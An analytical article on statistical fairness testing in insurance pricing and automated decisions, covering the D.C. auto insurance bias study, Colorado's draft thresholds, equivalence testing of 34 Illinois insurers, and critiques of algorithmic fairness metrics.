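ORCAA could link premiums to losses (the money insurers paid on claims) for 237,595 policies from 2019 and 2020. The last column shows the premium minus the losses, and all dollar figures are rounded.

| Inferred race | Average premium | Average losses | Loss ratio | Left after claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | $710 | $256 | 0.36 | $453 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | $735 | $280 | 0.38 | $455 |
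| Hispanic | $859 | $370 | 0.43 | $489 |
| Black | $1,024 | $612 | 0.60 | $413 |

Comparing premiums shows how much each group pays for car insurance, which the District requires drivers to buy. The loss ratio is the share of that money the group gets back in claims. Black drivers paid 1.44 times as much as white drivers, but their losses were 2.38 times as high. Insurers therefore paid out 60 cents in claims for every premium dollar from Black drivers and 36 cents for every dollar from white drivers.

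ORCAA's 2022 slides had proposed using the loss ratio because a low ratio can reveal excessive profit on a group. In D.C., white drivers had the lowest loss ratio. Equalising the ratios would have widened the premium gap. The average Black driver would have paid about $1,690 at the white drivers' ratio, or the average white driver would have paid about $430 at the Black drivers' ratio.

Fixed costs lower the loss ratio on cheap policies, as Appel had pointed out, but they cannot fully explain these figures. If every driver paid the same fixed charge plus at least the full cost of their group's expected claims, average premiums would differ by at least as much as average losses. Black drivers' premiums were $314 higher than white drivers', but their losses were $355 higher, so drivers were not charged this way unless losses in those two years were unusual.

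DISB had listed both premiums and loss ratios in 2022 as outcomes to study. It put premiums first because consumers notice the price they pay and because the premium data was relatively complete and comparable across insurers. The loss ratios come from only some of the policies and do not account for drivers' ages, records or coverage.

Losses also depend on more than how well people drive. DISB suggested that wealthier drivers can pay for some repairs without filing a claim, are more likely to park off the street, and tend to have better roads in their neighbourhoods. It also suggested that differences in enforcement might explain why Black drivers had more infractions. But its statement that there is "no evidence" that Black drivers are more accident-prone is hard to reconcile with its own finding that they had more at-fault accidents. It would have been more accurate to say only that DISB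 had no direct data on driving skill.

Resolving the conflict between the two outcomes depends on whether a group's higher losses are a legitimate explanation for its higher premiums. If a regulator accepts that each extra dollar of losses justifies an extra dollar of premiums, the $314 gap becomes a difference of about $41 in Black drivers' favour. A regulator who thinks the losses come largely from bad roads and street parking might agree that insurers have to recover the cost, but object to charging it to the people who live with those conditions. DISB suggested subsidies or refundable tax credits to address differences related to wealth.

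### Reactions to the study

DISB had released a draft for comment in 2024. The American Academy of Actuaries responded in a letter, *Report on Market Conduct Examination* (2024), objecting that DISB had not defined "harm" and that a higher average premium for one group is not harmful in itself. The Academy also listed missing factors, including deductibles, type of coverage, type of vehicle and annual mileage.

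Their more technical complaints were about the regression. ORCAA had sorted driving records into three broad categories, so a driver with one at-fault accident counted the same as a driver with three, although insurers typically add a surcharge for each accident. If Black drivers more often had several accidents, the regression would understate how much driving records explain. It also left out interactions, which are terms that let the effect of one factor depend on another. Insurers commonly use them, for instance to charge young unmarried men more than the separate effects of age, sex and marital status would add up to.

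DISB answered some of this in the final report. It described the potential harm as members of a protected group paying more because insurers rely on factors correlated with race, particularly when risk categories are imperfect. It explained that insurers record driving histories in too many ways for ORCAA to combine them without simplifying. When a name or address was missing or unusable, it reported, ORCAA inferred race from the remaining information. DISB acknowledged that factors were missing but did not add the data, and the regressions still had no interaction terms.

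The insurers thought the losses justified the differences in premiums. APCIA said that every group with higher premiums also had more accidents, claims and losses, according to Carrier Management. Average premiums and losses do rise in the same order across the four groups. But this does not show that insurers price individual drivers correctly, and a careful driver with poor credit could still be paying too much.

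The Consumer Federation of America saw "clear evidence of unintentional bias" and argued that the District has a special duty to prevent such bias because it requires drivers to carry insurance. The premium gap alone does not establish bias, and the federation itself asked DISB to investigate why Black drivers' losses were higher.

### The follow-up in 2026

DISB proposed a balancing test in January 2026. Legal Aid DC (2026), which provides free legal services, describes it as one of three "sieves" for the factors insurers use. The other two allow factors with a rational explanation and certain factors that insurers have used historically.

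The test divides a factor's contribution to predicting risk by how much of the premium gap the factor would explain, according to *Draft Initiative to Evaluate Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance* (2026), a letter from the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies. Unlike ORCAA's 2022 version, the test does not measure risk by the loss ratio, so it should not reject a factor merely because insurers have priced it accurately. However, DISB again gave no cut-off for the test's result.

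NAMIC wants DISB to withdraw or substantially revise the test, partly because the result can depend on the order in which DISB tests the factors. Suppose credit scores and home ownership each explain $60 of the gap alone, but only $80 together. DISB would attribute $60 to whichever it tested first and $20 to the other. NAMIC also warned that excluding predictive factors would make low-risk drivers subsidise high-risk ones.

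The American Academy of Actuaries' *Automobile Insurance Balancing Test* (2026) argued that the ratio is hard to interpret because its two parts are not comparable, and recommended weighing them qualitatively. It also called for DISB to test every factor, including the intuitive ones, because interested parties could lobby for exemptions. Legal Aid DC objected to the exemption for historical factors, arguing that redlining, the practice of denying services to minority neighbourhoods, also had decades of data behind it. It wants the law to prohibit some factors, including credit information, education and home ownership.

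DISB is also trying to find out why losses differ. For its *Unintentional Bias Claims Analysis*, it plans to collect the ten largest insurers' claims from 2022 to 2024 and compare them with city data on street lighting, potholes, speed cameras and other road conditions. DISB says there that the 2.38 ratio controls for characteristics such as age and driving record, but the figure in the 2024 report is one raw average divided by another.

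The draft data request would not resolve the dispute over pricing. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Data Call* (2026) notes that the request appears to cover only policies with claims, which would make it impossible to calculate how often drivers in each group file claims. NAMIC's *Draft Private Passenger Auto Claims and Policy Data Call* (2026) points out that it also omits premiums and credit-based insurance scores. DISB would need premiums to calculate new loss ratios, and both premiums and scores to run a credible balancing test on credit.

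## Thresholds and the limits of testing outcomes

ORCAA's framework leaves regulators to decide how small an unexplained gap must be, and the D.C. regulator did not set a threshold in its study. Colorado's Division of Insurance, which hired ORCAA to help implement a 2021 law against unfair discrimination in insurance, published a draft rule with numerical thresholds in September 2023. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) recounts that the draft would have required life insurers to test every year whether their use of external consumer data, meaning information about applicants from outside sources, led to racial discrimination.

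Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Insurance Pricing*, explain how the draft works. The insurer infers each applicant's race, then runs a regression of approvals or premiums on race, with a few approved control variables if it wishes. Two tests follow:

1. The model passes if no racial gap is statistically significant at the 5% level. A gap is significant at this level if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.
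2. If a gap is significant, the model can still pass, provided the gap is below 5 percentage points for approvals or 5% of the average premium for prices.

By June 2026 the Colorado Division of Insurance still had not adopted any testing rule. Its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused life insurers from describing their tests in the annual reports for 2024 and 2025, but said the Division would expect a description after that. The Division then dropped the deadline. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the waiver now lasts until the Division adopts testing rules and also covers car and health insurers.

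New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that screen candidates with automated tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. ORCAA sells these audits. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, without accounting for any legitimate factors. The law sets no minimum for this ratio, although 0.8 is the customary benchmark in American employment law.

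Ratios and differences can lead to opposite conclusions. If an employer interviews 10% of men and 6% of women, the gap of 4 percentage points is within Colorado's limit for approvals, but the ratio is only 0.6. If it interviews 60% of men and 54% of women, the 6-point gap is over Colorado's limit, but the ratio is much better, at 0.9. A regulator therefore has to choose between a ratio and a difference, as well as set the size of the threshold.

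There is little sign that the New York law works well. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies, which mostly examine whether employers comply with the law and what weaknesses in it might explain its lack of effect.

### What the regressions test

Huang and Hooker object that regulators prescribe regressions without saying which idea of fairness they mean. Because Colorado's draft makes the control variables optional, one insurer could compare raw averages while another compared people with similar risks, and both could say they had run the state's test. New York State's 2024 guidance also leaves this choice to insurers.

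The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade group, proposed a revision to Colorado's draft with a different test, which would check whether a model's output has the same relationship to actual results when the regression includes race as when it doesn't. An insurer could pass while charging one group much more, as long as that group's claims were correspondingly higher.

Explainable Fairness largely avoids this problem. The regulator has to name the outcome, the protected class and the legitimate factors, so anyone can see what the test measured.

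It is still open to Huang and Hooker's other main objection, that significance depends on the number of records as well as the size of the gap. A gap of a few dollars can be significant at a large insurer, while a much larger gap at a small insurer may not be. Colorado's second test solves this for the large insurer, since a tiny gap falls below the 5% limit, but not for the small one, which has already passed the first test. The approach in ORCAA's slides has the same weakness, since any gap that isn't significant is acceptable there too.

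### Making the insurer prove it

Huang and Hooker's remedy is equivalence testing, a method introduced in 1987 for showing that two drugs are close enough to count as equivalent. An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that the gap is zero, while an equivalence test starts from the assumption that the gap exceeds the threshold and requires the insurer to show that it doesn't.

Suppose the average premium is $1,000 and the threshold is 5%, or $50. The auditor estimates each insurer's gap and its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. The plausible range runs from 1.645 standard errors below the estimate to 1.645 above it. The insurer passes only if the whole range lies between −$50 and $50.

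| Insurer | Estimated gap | Standard error | Plausible range | Colorado's draft | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 | $10 | $4 to $36 | Pass | Pass |
| B | $60 | $40 | −$6 to $126 | Pass | Not enough information |
| C | $45 | $10 | $29 to $61 | Pass | Not enough information |
| D | $90 | $15 | $65 to $115 | Fail | Fail |

Insurer B passes Colorado's draft test because it has too little data for its $60 gap to be statistically significant. Insurer C's gap is significant, but it passes because the estimate is just under $50, and the draft doesn't account for the real possibility that the true gap is higher. Under the equivalence test, both insurers would have to gather more data.

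Small insurers may therefore price fairly but have too few records to prove it. The closer an insurer's true gap is to the threshold, the more records it needs. Under Huang and Hooker's formula, an insurer whose true gap is half the threshold needs four times as many records as one with no gap. Huang and Hooker recommend that a failed test lead to further investigation rather than automatic penalties.

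More records would not correct the errors that come from guessing people's race.

A regulator could add equivalence testing to ORCAA's loop without changing much else. Huang and Hooker also want the auditor to fix every choice, including the legitimate factors, before looking at the data, which is harder to reconcile with the loop. There, the company sees the gap before it proposes factors, so it has a strong incentive to propose only those that shrink the gap. A regulator could limit this by publishing the threshold and a list of eligible factors in advance.

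### The 34 Illinois insurers

Huang and Hooker followed Colorado in setting their main threshold for the Illinois car insurance quotes at 5% of the average premium, or $18.51. Even the smallest gap was nearly twice that, so every insurer failed. To pass, an insurer also had to meet the 0.8 benchmark, which allows premiums in minority areas to be up to 25% higher. At least three insurers would have passed on that measure alone. At Garrison Property and Casualty, for instance, premiums were about 9% higher in minority areas, with a plausible range of 8% to 11%.

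The choice of threshold determined the result for the insurers with the smallest gaps. Nobody has shown that 5% is the right figure, and Huang and Hooker would like future work to base it on what excess premiums cost consumers. In D.C., the exact figure would hardly have mattered, because the unexplained gap was $271 and 5% of Black drivers' average premium is only about $52.

Huang and Hooker also ran a proxy test that resembles another part of Colorado's draft. They regressed price on a measure of risk twice, with and without a variable for whether an area's population was mostly minority. If the coefficient on the risk measure changes between the two regressions, the measure was partly standing in for race.

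The usual formula for the standard error of the change treats the two regressions as independent, but both use the same prices, so much of their error is shared and cancels out in the comparison. Correcting for this made the standard error 92% smaller on average. All 34 insurers showed a significant change with the corrected formula, while none did with the usual one.

To flag an insurer, Huang and Hooker also required the coefficient to change by more than 10%, a limit they chose themselves. Sixteen insurers exceeded it. UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework*, an article from Huang's university, reported that these 16 "met both fairness criteria", which makes it sound as if they had passed. In fact they had met both conditions for a flag. (The paper gives the number as 17 in two places, but it names 16 insurers.)

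The flags don't show that the insurers used an improper factor. The risk measure was the average amount insurers paid out per vehicle in each zip code, and Huang and Hooker had accepted it as a legitimate factor in their other test.

### The category error

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2026), Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, raises an objection that no threshold can resolve. He argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people. In his view, the algorithm is one part of an institution that makes decisions, and only the institution as a whole can be fair or unfair.

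His best example is Kentucky, where judges began using risk scores to help set bail. White defendants benefited more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed bail more than judges in racially mixed urban areas, not because the scores were more biased than the judges. Within the same county, white and Black defendants saw similar increases in release. Examining the scores alone could not have revealed these differences between counties.

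ORCAA has a partial answer, because it tries to measure results for people. An auditor who had chosen release from jail as the outcome to test would have found the gap in Kentucky. The answer is stronger for insurance premiums, because the price is the customer's outcome. Huang's research gives another reason to test the final price. UNSW BusinessThink reports that insurers may adjust prices for expected demand after they estimate costs, so a fair cost model does not guarantee fair premiums.

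However, this defence depends on the choice of outcome and factors. A test of a hiring tool's scores does not show whom employers hire. If a regulator in Kentucky had accepted county as a legitimate factor, most of the gap would have disappeared from the results, along with the difference between judges that caused it.

Tests of gaps also don't measure whether a system does its job. A hiring tool that picked candidates at random would treat every group alike on average, and with enough data it would pass. Narayanan suspects that some real products are not much better than random selection. One video-interview tool gave a candidate a much higher score after journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let independent auditors check whether such tools predict job performance, but several have gained good publicity from bias audits. He cites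 a HireVue press release, among other sources. ORCAA could list poor predictions as a concern in an ethical matrix, but Explainable Fairness would not measure them.

Some objections would remain even if a system were accurate and had no gap between groups. If COMPAS made as many mistakes about white defendants as about Black defendants, people could still object to jailing anyone for a crime they might commit. In the Netherlands, a system that accused people of welfare fraud led to a scandal that brought down the government. Narayanan cites this case as an example of harm from a lack of procedural protections, such as a way to appeal.

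Narayanan and O'Neil agree that technical experts should not decide how large a gap is acceptable. In 2016, white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the neighbourhoods for efficiency and cost. Narayanan thinks that how far Amazon should have to correct such a disparity is a question for democratic politics. O'Neil would give questions like this to a regulator. That is more democratic than leaving them to a data scientist, though few voters will hear about details such as a 5% limit in a draft insurance rule.

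Narayanan and his textbook co-authors think fairness metrics are at best diagnostics, not constraints to satisfy. Their view is compatible with a study like D.C.'s, which measured a baseline, but it counts against using a threshold as a pass mark.

### Causes, remedies and broad systems

Even an accurate measurement of a gap does not show what caused it. Suppose an employer's interview rate is 10 percentage points lower for women than for men after accounting for experience. The résumé software may be giving women lower scores, or managers may be passing over women whom the software recommended. Retraining the software would help only in the first case. Huang and Hooker would follow a failed test by searching for the variables that drive the gap, but that search would not identify the managers as the cause.

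A threshold may also discourage companies from improving their models. Huang and Hooker cite research suggesting that firms invest less in accuracy when they expect to have to equalise outcomes, and that they do so in the settings where better models would matter most.

The test works best when an institution makes the same decision about many people and records the results. ChatGPT has no single outcome to average, and what happens to its users afterwards is mostly unrecorded. That helps explain why O'Neil concedes that nobody can audit it comprehensively. Her alternative of testing one high-risk use at a time is more practical, but it requires many tests. Checking ten uses for seven protected classes would take 70. At the 5% level, three or four would show a significant gap by chance even if there were no real gaps. Statisticians can correct for these false alarms, but the tests would still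 miss harmful uses that nobody thought to check.

### Who can require a test

Lending is the best example of what happens when regulators expect companies to test for discrimination. Federal law has prohibited discrimination in credit for about 50 years. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how lenders comply. Everyone they interviewed at a lender subject to this law described a dedicated fair-lending team.

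The interviewees gave most of the credit to regular examinations by regulators and much less to the threat of lawsuits. Financial regulators can inspect a lender without waiting for a complaint, but the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law relies almost entirely on complaints. One interviewee had seen no regular bias testing in insurance and did not expect any unless the law required it.

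Examinations led lenders to test their models, but did not produce a common standard. Some lenders built thousands of alternative models and chose the fairest one that performed within 1% or 2% of the original. Others removed one variable at a time, or rejected any alternative that performed even slightly worse. One lender often skipped statistical tests for ordinary credit models because it was confident it could justify those models. Business managers usually made the final decision.

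Several interviewees wanted the regulator to give them a numerical threshold, which supports O'Neil's view that regulators should set it. However, the lack of a fixed method also allowed some lenders to try better ones. The interviews cannot show how much discrimination the programmes prevented, and they did not include smaller lenders or state regulators.

The federal government has since withdrawn much of its support for such testing. Early in 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in a memo that it would no longer pursue bias cases "based solely on statistical evidence", which is the only kind of evidence that Explainable Fairness produces. President Trump then suggested in an executive order that liability for disparate impact is unconstitutional. By mid-2026 the Bureau had finalised a rule removing disparate impact from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity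 Act. As Black and colleagues point out, the rule does not settle whether the Act itself prohibits disparate impact, and courts have consistently found that it does. Disparate impact also remains part of the Fair Housing Act.

States can still require tests under their own laws, but enforcement may be light at first. Colorado has rewritten its 2024 law on AI discrimination to focus more on real-world outcomes, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026). The draft rules for the new version take effect in January 2027, and the state's attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise is not binding and asked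 for at least a year's delay.

Insurance may be a better place for regular testing, because state insurance departments already have the power to examine companies. The D.C. study was itself a market conduct examination. In December 2026 Connecticut proposed ongoing testing of the AI that insurers use in underwriting and claims (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings state regulators together, is also expanding a pilot for evaluating insurers' AI (Law360, *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*).
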